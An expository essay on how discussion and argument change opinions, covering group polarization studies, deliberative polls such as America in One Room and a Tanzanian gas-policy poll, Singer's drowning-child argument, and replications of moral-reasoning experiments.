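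People may also talk themselves only into positions they hardly care about. Few people have strong feelings about how many cinemas will be open in three years, and in Sweden people tended to correct the answer when their views were strongest and most confident. Schools and the environment are real political issues, but a student may never have thought about who should run elementary schools. Theory doesn't clearly predict that importance protects people, however. Sarup (1981), in *Role playing, issue importance, and attitude change*, points out that three theories of attitude change, including the discomfort theory that Festinger and Carlsmith tested, make competing predictions about how an issue's importance affects whether playing a role works better than passive exposure.

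The objection is stronger for values. The debaters' factual beliefs and their predictions about other debates are closer to scores than to weights. Their donations are the closest measure of what they cared about, and these changed least, although at the online competitions the donation question came last in a hurried survey and some debaters may not have paid it much attention. Before the debate, the debaters' existing politics affected their donations almost four times as much as the side they had to argue. Strandberg and colleagues suggest giving people false feedback about their values to see whether defending it would make them more altruistic, fair or patriotic, but their own experiments covered only opinions about particular policies.

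## Does discussion make opinions more extreme or more moderate?

In 1969 the psychologists Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni had small groups of French secondary-school students discuss General de Gaulle and Americans. On average the students began with a mildly good opinion of de Gaulle and a mildly bad one of Americans, and discussion strengthened both. Psychologists call it group polarization when a group's average opinion moves further in the direction it already leaned. In politics, "polarization" usually means two camps moving apart, but a group can polarize in the psychologists' sense while its members come to agree more with one another.

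In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie studied 63 people in Colorado who discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Some groups came from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and others from Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative, so participants from the two cities ended up further apart. In *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (2010), the same researchers add that opinions within the groups became more alike, and that even the views people gave anonymously became more extreme, which suggests that they weren't only going along with the group in public.

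Groups can move in one direction without sharing a political outlook. *Deliberating About Dollars* (Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman, 2000) studied more than 500 mock juries with over 3,000 members. Juries that had to agree on a sum of money systematically chose more than their median juror had favoured beforehand. The researchers think that arguments for higher awards have a built-in advantage in discussion. Something similar may have happened to the women who wrote about posters, since they found it easier to praise a poster of a cat on a rope than one of Monet's water lilies.

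### One-sided arguments and comparison with others

Psychologists have two main explanations for group polarization. One is that people who lean the same way mostly know arguments for the same side, and they pool these arguments when they talk. Suppose five neighbours are discussing a plan to close their high street to cars. There are six arguments for the plan and two against, and each neighbour knows two of the arguments for it and one against.

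| | Arguments for | Arguments against |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1, 2 | A |
| Ben | 3, 4 | B |
| Carla | 5, 6 | A |
| David | 1, 4 | B |
| Eve | 2, 5 | A |

If each neighbour's support depends on the share of arguments she knows that favour the plan, they all start at 67 per cent. Once they have shared all their arguments, each knows six for the plan and two against, and support rises to 75 per cent. If support depends instead on how many more arguments she knows for the plan than against it, that difference rises from one to four. Support rises even though nobody has misled anyone, because each neighbour has learned four new arguments for the plan and only one against it.

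The same process can also moderate people's views. Suppose that five opponents of the plan join the meeting. Each knows two arguments against it and one in favour, and together they know six against and two in favour. Their six include A and B, and the supporters already know their two in favour. The ten neighbours then hold six arguments on each side. After pooling them, the supporters fall from 67 per cent to 50 and the opponents rise from 33 per cent to 50. A leaflet listing all twelve arguments could have the same effect on the five supporters without the opponents present, provided the supporters took in the arguments against the plan.

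The other explanation is that people compare themselves with the rest of the group. Suppose Anna thinks she is keener on the plan than most people. She rates it 7 out of 10 and guesses that a typical neighbour would rate it 5. At the meeting she finds that the others are also at about 7. If she wants to stay keener than most, she has to move to 8. Or perhaps she always wanted to say 8, and only now believes that nobody will think her a fanatic. In either case, learning the others' ratings is enough to move her, even if she hears none of their reasons.

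Daniel Isenberg reviewed the experiments on both explanations in 1986. He found substantial support for each, with larger effects for the pooling of arguments. The two can operate together. People thinking alone may do something similar to pooling when the thoughts they come up with all support their first impression.

### How a deliberative poll works

Cass Sunstein, one of the researchers behind the Colorado experiment, has written of a "law of group polarization". The political scientist James Fishkin thinks a different kind of discussion avoids polarization. Since 1994 he and his colleagues have run deliberative polls, which survey a random sample of people before and after they read balanced material and discuss it in moderated groups. The aim is to find out what the public would think if it had the time and information to consider an issue properly.

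1. The organisers draw a random sample of the public and survey its members before telling them anything about the issues.
2. Those who agree to attend receive a briefing that sets out the arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory committee whose members hold different views checks it for balance.
3. The organisers assign the participants at random to small groups. In each group, a trained moderator tries to cover the arguments on both sides without hinting at a view.
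4. Each group agrees on questions to put to a panel of experts or politicians who disagree with one another.
5. The participants fill in the first questionnaire again, in confidence. The groups never vote or try to reach an agreement.
6. Where possible, a control group answers both questionnaires without reading or discussing anything. The organisers can then subtract its change from the participants' change, which removes the effect of anything in the news that moved everyone.

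Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, argue that this design weakens both causes of group polarization. The briefing, the mixed groups and the panels balance the arguments, and the confidential questionnaire removes much of the pressure to keep up with the group. They also expect opponents to move closer together, because most partisans arrive having heard only their own side's case, and they expect people to weigh arguments more carefully when they know they will have to give reasons to strangers.

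### America in One Room

Fishkin and colleagues tested this in September 2019 with an event called America in One Room. A stratified random sample of 526 registered American voters spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy, and all but three finished. They alternated between discussions in groups of about 13 and expert panels, each lasting 90 minutes. A control group of 844 answered essentially the same questionnaires at home.

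The participants rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). The researchers classed 26 of these as extremely polarized. On each of the 26, at least 15 per cent of Democrats had chosen one end of the scale and at least 15 per cent of Republicans had chosen the other, and most other members of each party with a view leaned towards their own party's end. The table shows average ratings for some of the proposals whose ratings changed most.

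| Proposal | Democrats before | Democrats after | Republicans before | Republicans after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.3 | 2.4 | 7.1 | 4.7 |
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to return | 3.3 | 2.4 | 7.9 | 5.3 |
| Keep protecting immigrants who arrived illegally as children | 8.7 | 9.3 | 4.6 | 6.1 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 7.2 | 8.6 | 4.2 | 6.2 |
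| Fund a savings bond for every newborn child | 6.8 | 3.5 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | 8.3 | 6.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

These are large changes for one weekend. The share of Republicans who wanted to admit fewer refugees fell from 65 per cent to 34. The share of Democrats who supported the savings bonds fell from 62 per cent to 21, as Democrats worried about the cost of several proposals given the national debt. They also doubted that a single minimum wage would suit every part of the country.

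The two parties' averages moved closer on 22 of the 26 proposals. The control group hardly changed, and on 20 proposals the parties converged significantly more among participants than among controls. The parties moved significantly closer on only five of the 21 less polarized proposals, so the weekend narrowed gaps mainly where they were wide.

Participants who started at 0 or 10 moved closer to their opponents on all 26 proposals. Extreme ratings usually drift towards the middle when people answer twice, which explains some of this movement, but the participants converged significantly more than the control group on every proposal.

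A weekend of discussion can bring two parties closer together and still leave the group as a whole with a stronger opinion than it had before. On refugees, Democrats were already on the "oppose" side and moved further from the middle, while Republicans moved towards them by a larger amount. On the trade agreement, both parties became more favourable. The simple average of their ratings rose from 5.7 to 7.4, so the partisans as a whole moved further in the direction they already leaned, which psychologists would call group polarization. The same thing happened in the other direction on savings bonds, where the average fell from 4.8, just below neutral, to 2.4.

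The participants also came to feel warmer towards the other party. On a "feeling thermometer", where higher numbers mean warmer feelings, Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35. In the control group both ratings changed by less than a point. Fishkin and colleagues explain the warming with the psychologist Gordon Allport's idea that hostile groups come to like each other better when they meet as equals and work together on a shared task with the support of institutions. Here the shared task was writing questions for an expert panel.

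Participants still felt cooler toward the other party than toward their own, which Democrats rated at about 74 and Republicans at about 66. Those who had taken the most extreme positions warmed the most. Among the ten Republicans with the most extreme answers, the average rating of Democrats rose from 5 to 29. Some of that rise would be expected from people who start near the bottom of a scale, and ten people are too few to show much.

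### What remains after three months

After a deliberative poll, people go back to their usual friends and news. Fishkin and colleagues found that some effects of America in One Room faded, but more than a year later, participants' voting intentions still differed strongly from the control group's.

There are more detailed figures for a later online edition of the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room*, which covered how Americans run their elections. The organisers again surveyed more than 500 participants and a control group about three months afterwards. The table shows the percentage of participants who agreed with each position.

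| Position | Before | End of the event | Three months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore voting rights to people who have left prison | 50 | 65 | 58 |
| Do not let party representatives challenge voters' eligibility at the polls | 49 | 72 | 59 |
| Make sure that everyone who wants to vote can do so | 75 | 92 | 85 |
| Use ranked-choice voting in congressional primaries | 44 | 53 | 49 |
| Audit a random sample of ballots in each election | 57 | 64 | 64 |
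| Make each state's chief electoral officer non-partisan | 49 | 54 | 54 |

Across these six positions, about three fifths of the change remained. The largest changes shrank the most, while the two smallest did not fade. Among Republicans, support for restoring voting rights to former prisoners rose from 35 per cent to 57 and then fell to 48.

The share of the opinion change that lasted is probably lower. The Lab's summary lists only policy changes that still differed significantly from the control group's after three months, so it would omit any proposal on which everyone had returned to their earlier view. Still, a loss of about two fifths in three months is much less than a complete return. It also suggests that participants were not just trying to please their hosts at the end of the weekend, since they had much less reason to do so three months later.

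### Reading, reflecting or talking

A deliberative poll gives people a briefing, time to think, group discussions and expert panels, and any of these might cause the changes in their opinions. *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, by Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, describes an experiment that separated some of them, run inside a poll in and around New Haven, Connecticut, in March 2002. The 133 participants discussed whether to expand the regional airport and whether towns should share the tax revenue from new businesses. All of them had received briefings on both issues. A random half of the groups discussed the airport on Saturday morning and taxes in the afternoon, and the other half did the reverse. Everyone answered the questionnaire again between the two sessions.

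Almost all the change in attitudes on taxes came from the weekend itself. The researchers scored attitudes from −1 (strongly preferring that each town keep its own revenue) to +1 (strongly preferring that towns share it, by voluntary agreement or with state incentives). By the middle of Saturday, the people who had discussed taxes had moved 0.31 towards sharing. Those who had discussed the airport had received the same briefing but had moved 0.01 away from sharing. They then moved 0.32 towards sharing when they discussed taxes.

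The airport results were different. Support for expanding the service, as opposed to ending it, fell by 0.17 among those who had discussed it and by 0.08 among those who had not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of the change seems to have happened before the weekend, as people read the briefing and talked to friends and family. Farrar and colleagues suspect this is because people already knew the airport issue well. In the previous year, the main local newspaper had printed 74 articles about expanding the airport and seven that mentioned revenue-sharing. Two issues are too few to confirm this explanation, but it fits the earlier finding that well-informed people's attitudes are harder to change.

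*Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse* (Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues, 2020) describes a larger test in Tanzania, run after the country found natural gas off its coast. The researchers surveyed 2,001 adults across the country and chose some at random to watch a half-hour video on the pros and cons of various gas policies. They invited 401 of those viewers, also chosen at random, to two days of small-group discussions and expert sessions in Dar es Salaam. Interviewers phoned everyone some weeks later. The table shows how far each group's views moved, in standard deviations, compared with people who received neither.

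| | Video only | Video and two-day event |
|---|---|---|
| Support for exporting gas | −0.02 | 0.27 |
| Support for saving the revenue | 0.01 | −0.04 |
| Support for paying the revenue out in cash | −0.01 | −0.29 |
| Support for spending it on social services | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Support for transparency and oversight | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Knowledge about the gas | 0.13 | 0.33 |

The video taught people something but did not measurably change their opinions. The event changed several of their opinions by about as much as a persuasive message typically does, although nobody there was supposed to be persuading anyone. It did not change people's wish to spend the money soon, which was already strong.

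Sandefur and colleagues conclude that deliberation, not information, caused the changes. That goes slightly too far, because the people at the event also spent two days with experts and learned more than those who only watched the video. In New Haven, too, each half-day included both group discussion and a panel. These experiments show that a leaflet or a short video does little to change opinions, but not whether neighbours or experts changed people's minds.

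*When Does Deliberation Begin?* (2003) suggests that discussion may matter less than its supporters think. Goodin and Niemeyer followed a citizens' jury that considered an environmental issue in Australia. The jurors' attitudes changed more while they were receiving information than during the formal discussion. Goodin and Niemeyer attribute this to "deliberation within", meaning that the jurors were weighing the matter privately as they listened. This was one jury, and the information came first, when the jurors had the most room to change. But the result is compatible with the other two experiments, since listening to witnesses for days is closer to an expert panel than to reading a leaflet.

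### Who comes, who steers and who evaluates

Most people invited to a deliberative poll may turn it down. In New Haven, 133 of the 1,032 people interviewed came. A third of those who came had been to graduate school, compared with 22 per cent of those who stayed away. People willing to spend a weekend discussing politics with strangers may also be more open to changing their minds, and a control group that only fills in questionnaires at home does not remove this difference. The control group for America in One Room was at least similar to the participants at the start, with almost the same feelings about the other party.

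The New Haven experiment partly avoids the problem because it compared attendees with other attendees. The Tanzania study handles it better. Of the 401 people invited, 370 attended, and the researchers compared everyone they had invited, including those who stayed at home, with everyone they had not. The event therefore seems to change ordinary people's views, not only those of enthusiasts.

Moderators could also influence their groups. Sandefur and colleagues cite an earlier study in which Macartan Humphreys and colleagues found that discussion leaders largely determined the results of public meetings about oil money in São Tomé and Príncipe. After America in One Room, more than 90 per cent of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group, though people do not always notice when someone influences them. In Tanzania the researchers randomly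 assigned moderators to groups and recorded the moderators' own opinions beforehand. Participants' views afterwards were unrelated to their moderator's.

That test cannot detect a bias that all the groups shared, even with random assignment. Every group got the same briefing, which may have made one side's case better than the other's. On all five of the polarized immigration proposals in Dallas, Republicans moved towards the Democrats' position, which could suggest that the briefing favoured the Democrats. But Democrats moved towards the Republicans' position on the savings bonds and the minimum wage, so any slant did not favour one party throughout.

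Most reports of these successes come from the people who run the polls. Fishkin is an author of the studies in Dallas, New Haven and Tanzania, and he owns the trademark on the name "Deliberative Polling", which he uses to support research at Stanford. The Tanzanian study has the best safeguards, because the researchers publicly registered their main outcome measures before the event and have published their data, so others can check the results. Sunstein, for his part, was testing a law he had named.

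The researchers in Tanzania also looked for group polarization directly. If it had occurred, people whose group happened to lean towards exporting the gas should have ended up keener on exporting it than people whose group leaned the other way. They found no such pattern in the 25 groups of about 15 people each, and no special influence from the initial views of men, richer people or educated people. However, the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect.

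Robert Luskin, Gaurav Sood, Fishkin and Kyu Hahn (2022) analysed a much larger dataset, with 2,601 combinations of a group and an issue from 21 deliberative polls. They found that groups did not routinely or strongly become more uniform, move towards the nearer extreme or drift towards the views of their more privileged members. If anything, groups moved very slightly towards the middle. Luskin and Fishkin had organised many of these polls, so an independent analysis would be useful, but the result agrees with the one from Tanzania.

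### Changes that averages hide

A group's average opinion can stay the same while its members' opinions change. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) measured this in two large online deliberative polls run with Meta. The 2022 poll, on safety in virtual worlds, had 6,342 participants in 32 countries. The 2023 poll, on generative AI, had 1,529 participants. An automated moderator ran the group discussions, and both polls had control groups.

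Their measure is Kendall's τ. Among pairs of participants who differed in how favourable they were to a proposal at the start, τ is the share that keep their order at the end minus the share that reverse it. It is 1 if every pair keeps its order, even if everyone has moved ten places to the left, and 0 if as many pairs reverse as keep it.

In 2022, the median τ across 71 questions was 0.296 for the controls and 0.248 for the participants. In 2023, across 44 questions, it was 0.385 for the controls and 0.327 for the participants. The participants reshuffled more than the controls on 97 per cent of the questions in 2022 and 93 per cent in 2023, so the difference is very consistent, but it is small. A τ of 0.296 means about 65 per cent of pairs kept their order, and 0.248 means about 62 per cent did. The controls, who had only answered the same survey twice, reshuffled almost as much as the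 participants.

Results on the spread of opinion were mixed. Among the controls, disagreement shrank slightly on almost every question. Among the participants in 2022, it shrank on 43 questions and grew on 28, while in 2023 it grew on only four of the 44. People with extreme opinions moved towards the average slightly more than the controls did. Caluwaerts and colleagues' 2023 review of eighty papers, which Goyal and colleagues cite, is also inconclusive, with roughly as many papers reporting that deliberation increased polarization as reporting that it reduced it.

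Goyal and colleagues suggest that reshuffling is a sign of people reconsidering their views rather than drifting together towards the middle. Their analysis of a third event points to another possibility, that people may move towards the side they hear more support for. The event, run with American colleges and universities in 2021, had 617 participants in 116 online groups. An AI model rated each of 6,232 statements as opposing the proposal (0), neutral (1) or supporting it (2). Where the statements in a group averaged 1.5 instead of 1, the group's average opinion shifted about 0.8 points further in favour on a scale from 0 to 10. The relation was almost as strong among people who had said nothing on that proposal, about 28 per cent of each group. It was stronger in groups that backed up their statements with examples and anecdotes. Whether the statements contained new ideas made no detectable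 difference.

These correlations could arise because people who had already come to support a proposal before the discussion spoke in its favour. The silent participants make this less likely to be the full explanation, but they had read the same briefing as the others. If the correlations do reflect influence, members of each group move towards the views its speakers happen to express. People in different groups would then change places in the overall ranking, and τ would fall, even if nobody had weighed the arguments especially well.

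This seems to conflict with the Tanzania study, where the group someone was in made no detectable difference. But the researchers in Tanzania measured what the group's members thought beforehand, whereas Goyal and colleagues measured what people said. The two may differ when a briefing or a moderator brings up arguments that few members had in mind beforehand.

Discussion can also change how people see the choice in front of them. In New Haven there were four options for tax revenue, ranging from complete local control to sharing required by the state. Preferences are "single-peaked" if everyone sees the options as lying along that line and likes them less the further they are from their favourite. Otherwise, majority voting can fail to produce a winner. Suppose a third of voters prefer X to Y to Z, a third prefer Y to Z to X and a third prefer Z to X to Y. Two thirds then prefer X to Y,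 two thirds prefer Y to Z, and two thirds prefer Z to X, so every option loses to another. Participants did not all come to want the same thing, but the share whose rankings fitted a single line rose from 52 per cent at the start to 80 per cent by the end.

### Why the results differ

Part of the contrast between Colorado and Dallas comes from what the researchers measured. In Colorado they looked at whether like-minded groups became more extreme, and in Dallas at whether opponents moved closer together. Both can happen at once. Democrats in Dallas became more opposed to cutting refugee numbers, just as the Boulder liberals became more liberal, but Republicans moved further in the same direction, so the gap between the parties narrowed.

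The rest of the contrast probably comes mainly from the arguments people heard. Each Colorado group came from one like-minded city, so its members would mostly have pooled arguments for one side. The Dallas groups were mixed, and their moderators worked through a briefing that covered both sides. As the high street example shows, pooling arguments can make opinions more extreme or more moderate, depending on who takes part. Isenberg also found the larger effects for this explanation.

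Confidential answers and the absence of a group verdict seem to matter less. Deliberative polls, unlike mock juries, don't require people to agree on a figure, which should reduce the pressure to conform. But the opinions people gave anonymously in Colorado also became more extreme, so privacy alone does not prevent group polarization.

Balanced information does not seem to be enough by itself either. The video in Tanzania and the tax briefing in New Haven changed almost nothing until people met to discuss them. Neither study tested its material on like-minded groups, so we cannot tell from them whether a good moderator with balanced material could have kept the participants in Boulder from becoming more liberal.

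## Can argument carry people to extreme moral conclusions?

In the discussion experiments, opinions mostly moved by a point or two on a scale. A moral argument can in principle move someone much further, because a person who accepts its premises has to accept whatever follows from them, including claims she would have rejected before hearing the argument. The most famous example is about how much people in rich countries owe to people in poor ones.

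### The child in the pond

In November 1971, after a cyclone and a civil war, at least nine million people from East Bengal were refugees. Keeping them alive for a year would cost an estimated £464 million, and the rest of the world had given about £65 million. Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, argued that ordinary people in affluent countries were doing wrong by not giving far more. The argument needs only three premises:

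1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
2. If we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it.
3. People in affluent countries can prevent some of this suffering and death by giving money, without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance.

Hardly anyone would reject the first premise. To illustrate the second, Singer imagines walking past a shallow pond and seeing a child drowning in it. He ought to wade in, because muddy clothes matter very little next to a child's death. Singer thought relief organisations made the third premise true, since their staff could direct aid to a refugee in Bengal almost as well as a donor could help someone on the same street.

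The principle is more demanding than it looks, because it takes no account of distance or of how many other people could help. A stranger ten thousand miles away has as strong a claim to help as a neighbour's child ten yards away, and a person at the pond still has to go in even if several others are standing round doing nothing. Some people reply that £5 from everyone would be enough for all the refugees, so nobody has to give more than £5. Singer answers that this would be right if everyone gave £5, but they won't, so a larger gift still prevents suffering.

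Singer's argument implies that someone who buys new clothes to look well dressed, when her old ones would keep her warm, is doing something wrong. Giving the money away would be her duty, not an act of generosity. Singer thinks people may even have to go on giving until giving another pound would cause them and their families as much suffering as it would relieve. He accepts that, as the world is, we ought to be working full time to relieve suffering of this kind. He also offers a milder premise, which requires giving only when people would sacrifice nothing morally significant, but he says that acting on even this one would fundamentally change our lives.

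### Accepting, rejecting or living with the conflict

Suppose a reader finds all three premises plausible but the conclusion absurd. The conclusion follows from the premises, so she must be wrong somewhere. She can accept the conclusion and either start giving or admit that she falls short, as Singer expected most people to.

She can also reject a premise, most likely the second. Perhaps it is permissible to put one's own family and projects first, even when a stranger's need is greater. Or perhaps the pond case is a poor guide to famine relief. A *Study Guide* to Singer's paper groups these objections under salience, repeatability and emergencies. Repeatability seems the most serious, because someone may be sure that she should save one drowning child without being sure that she should spend her life saving one after another.

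The reader can also leave the conflict unresolved, and say that each premise is probably true, the conclusion is probably false and she can't find the mistake. Many readers probably do this. But she can do it consistently only up to a point. If she is 90 per cent sure of each of the three premises, the chance that at least one is false is at most 30 per cent, so she should be at least 70 per cent sure of the conclusion. If she is 95 per cent sure that the conclusion is false, her doubts about the three premises have to add up to at least 95 per cent. Then there must be at least one premise that she is no more than about 68 per cent sure of, which is much less than "plausible" suggested.

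The philosopher John Rawls described a way of working through such conflicts and called its end point reflective equilibrium. A person starts with the judgments about particular cases that she is most confident in and looks for principles that explain them. Where a principle and a judgment clash, she revises whichever she has less reason to trust, and continues until they fit together. For example, she might weaken Singer's principle so that it requires her to save the child and give away a tenth of her income, but no more. If she then considers a new case and finds that the weaker principle allows her to walk past a second drowning child because she has already saved one this year, she will probably want to revise it again.

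Singer gives everyday judgments much less weight than this. In his view, the fact that most people don't condemn luxury has no bearing on whether his conclusion is true. He suggests that societies condemn killing and stealing because they can't function without such rules, but can function well without helping outsiders. If that is why we excuse people who don't give, our excusing them is poor evidence that they do nothing wrong. This is a fair point, but the same doubt applies to our judgment about the drowning child in the pond, because our certainty may come partly from the child being right in front of us.

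Reflective equilibrium does not guarantee agreement either. Two people who start from different judgments can each reach a consistent position and still disagree. A person can also make her views consistent by giving up the wrong one.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people revise their moral principles in response to particular cases. Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015) gave participants a dilemma in which nearly everyone thinks it would be wrong to do whatever produces the most good overall. Many participants had endorsed a principle that required exactly that. After considering the dilemma, they believed in the principle less, and the change lasted at least several hours.

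### Ten steps at 90 per cent

Singer's argument is short, so anyone who doubts it can examine each premise closely. Suppose instead that a man reasons in ten steps from the claim that animal suffering is bad to the conclusion that people ought to wipe out wild predators, and he thinks each step is 90 per cent likely to be right. If the steps are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent.

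This is easy to miss while following the argument. At each step the man decides that it seems right, then treats it as settled while he considers the next one. When he reaches the tenth step, he has in mind only his 10 per cent doubt about that step, so he feels 90 per cent sure of a conclusion that is 35 per cent likely by his own estimates. If he then treats the tenth step as settled too, he becomes certain of the conclusion.

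The table shows the chance that every step is right, for arguments of different lengths.

| Confidence in each step | 3 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 97% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

The steps in a real argument are rarely independent. If ten steps each have a 90 per cent chance of being right, the chance that they are all right could be as high as 90 per cent, which happens when they rest on the same assumption and are either all right or all wrong. It could also be as low as zero, because if no two steps can be wrong at once, the ten 10 per cent chances of error add up to a certainty that one step is wrong. The conclusion may also be true even if the argument for it fails.

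This sort of calculation can be abused, because anyone can make a good argument look hopeless by cutting it into twenty pieces and giving each a probability of 90 per cent. If someone is 90 per cent sure of a claim and divides it into three parts, she should be about 96 or 97 per cent sure of each part. Otherwise she has changed her mind about the claim just by dividing it.

Even a 35 per cent chance that Singer is right gives a person good reason to give more than she does now, and she can stop if she changes her mind. The extinction of wolves, however, would be hard to undo, so how confident the man needs to be depends on what he proposes to do.

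### Do people reason their way to moral judgments?

This arithmetic matters only if people form moral judgments by following arguments. Haidt (2001), in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, argues that they usually don't. On this view, people judge by quick intuition and then reason to justify the judgment. In the standard example, an adult brother and sister sleep together once, in secret, using contraception. Many people say this is wrong, give reasons that the story has already ruled out, and still say it is wrong when they run out of reasons.

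Haidt allowed that a person can override a weak intuition with logic, and that thinking about a situation can bring a new intuition to mind. He also thought that people influence one another's judgments a good deal. So the disagreement is mainly about how often and how much private reasoning changes moral judgments.

The psychologist Joshua Greene gives reasoning a larger role. In his "dual-process" theory, automatic emotional reactions favour rules such as "do not kill", while slower, deliberate thought favours the utilitarian option, the one that does the most good overall. If he is right, we would expect people who think more to be more willing to accept sacrificing one person to save several.

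Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012), in *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment*, tested this with puzzles that have tempting wrong answers, like the bat-and-ball problem. Some participants did the puzzles before judging three dilemmas, on the assumption that this would make them more reflective, and the others did them afterwards. In one dilemma, a submarine captain can save his crew only by shooting an injured man who is going to die anyway. Pereira (2024), in *Replication of Experiment 1 by Paxton, Unger, and Greene (2012, Cognitive Science)*, gives the results of this experiment and of two attempts to repeat it, by Attie and Knobe in 2017 and by a student, Fereday, in 2019. The table shows how acceptable people found the sacrifice, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable).

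| | Puzzles first | Dilemmas first |
|---|---|---|
| Paxton, Ungar and Greene | 3.77 | 3.25 |
| Attie and Knobe | 3.19 | 2.99 |
| Fereday | 3.54 | 3.66 |

The difference in the original study barely reached the conventional threshold for statistical significance, and neither later study came close. Attie and Knobe tested about 300 people, roughly three times as many as the original study. Paxton and colleagues reported finding the effect with a different dilemma in 2014, but that test seems to have involved only 17 people. Pereira suspected that many online participants already knew the puzzles, and planned a new version with less familiar ones. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, a page in its replication atlas, lists no successes and two failures, one of which was an attempt to recover the effect after an earlier failure.

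In their other experiment, Paxton and colleagues gave people the story about the brother and sister and an argument that what the two did was acceptable. Some people read a strong argument, that disgust at incest evolved to prevent birth defects and so has no bearing on a couple using contraception. Others read a weak one, that the act increased love in the world. The strong argument made people more accepting than the weak one, but only when they had to reflect for two minutes before answering.

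This result was a good reply to Haidt because it used his own story, and the stronger argument was more persuasive once people had time to think about it. But Herec and colleagues (2022), in *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, repeated the experiment twice with Czech students, following plans registered in advance. With 347 students, neither the strength of the argument nor the time to reflect made any difference. With 717, the stronger argument had a very small effect, which was no larger among those who had two minutes to reflect.

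Wim De Neys and Bence Bago questioned the assumption that utilitarian answers take thought. In a 2019 paper, they asked people for an immediate answer to each moral dilemma, under time pressure and while remembering something else, then let them think for as long as they liked. Most of the people who ended with a utilitarian answer had given it at the start. De Neys (2020), in *Morality, Normativity, and the Good System 2 Fallacy*, argues that researchers often wrongly assume that whatever people conclude after deliberating must be correct. Greene (2023), in *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow*, accepts that these dilemmas do not set a fast process against a slow one, but still thinks that studies of people with brain damage show separate emotional and rational responses in conflict.

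Other recent work suggests that reflection has the opposite effect from the one Greene predicted. In a study reported in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025), people who thought about the reasons for their choices paid more attention to moral rules but no more to consequences. So there is no good evidence that reflection reliably makes people utilitarian.

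Arguments themselves seem to have some effect. Corral and Rutchick (2023) used two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the "switch" version, someone can divert it onto a track where it will kill one person, and most people approve. In the "footbridge" version, the only way to stop it is to push a man off a bridge into its path, and most people disapprove. In the first two experiments, each with about 800 people, participants read arguments against the usual answer, arguments for it, both, or neither.

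Reading arguments against the usual answer made people less likely to give it in the switch version of the trolley problem, by at least about a third of a standard deviation. In the footbridge version, where intuitions are stronger, these arguments mostly made no reliable difference. Reading arguments for the usual answer had no effect, perhaps because people had already thought of them, and neither did waiting for two minutes. This is roughly what Haidt's theory predicts, since he allowed that reasoning can override a weak intuition. So people will move a little towards an unfamiliar view when given reasons for it, and least where they feel most strongly.

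### A class on eating meat

People can change how they rate an action without changing their behavior. In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) tested whether argument affects behavior among 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes at the University of California, Riverside. Some discussion groups studied the ethics of eating meat. They read a ten-page article by the philosopher James Rachels, who argues that enjoying the taste of meat does not justify the suffering of farmed animals. They discussed it for 50 minutes and could also watch a short film made by campaigners. The other groups did the same with the ethics of giving to charity. Cokelet and Singer expected the meat groups to buy less meat, while Schwitzgebel expected no detectable difference.

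In an anonymous questionnaire about a week later, 43 per cent of students in the meat groups agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 per cent in the charity groups. The researchers also obtained records of 13,642 purchases that 495 of the students made with their campus cards. In the meat groups, the share of purchases of at least $4.99 that contained meat fell from 52 per cent to 45 per cent. In the charity groups, it stayed at 52 per cent.

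The test was not fully randomised. In the spring term, students joined groups that looked identical when they enrolled, so the sorting was close to random, but in the autumn the university's timetable had more influence on the sorting. All the assistants who taught the meat groups were vegetarians, and some told their students so. The researchers also sent students a $10 voucher for a campus restaurant, where the two groups bought meals without meat at the same rate, just 10 per cent. Only a third of the students used the voucher, so this is weak evidence against an effect.

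*Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023) reports a follow-up with 730 students, most of whose teaching assistants ate meat. All of them read and discussed Rachels's article, and about half also watched the film. The share who thought eating factory-farmed meat unethical rose from 37 to 54 per cent, and the rise was about the same with or without the film. The researchers had purchase records for only 113 of these students, whom they compared with 226 students who were not in the classes.

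| Purchases of at least $4.99 that contained meat | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First study, meat groups | 52% | 45% |
| First study, charity groups | 52% | 52% |
| Follow-up, article and film | 51% | 37% |
| Follow-up, article only | 50% | 47% |
| Follow-up, students not in the classes | 52% | 53% |

The fall among students who only read and discussed the article could easily be chance. When the researchers also counted smaller purchases, meat fell from 30 to 25 per cent of purchases in this group, which just reached statistical significance. The article and discussion alone probably had some effect on what students bought, but the evidence is much better for combining them with a film of factory farms. Students' meat purchases fell by about the same amount whether or not their teaching assistant was a vegetarian.

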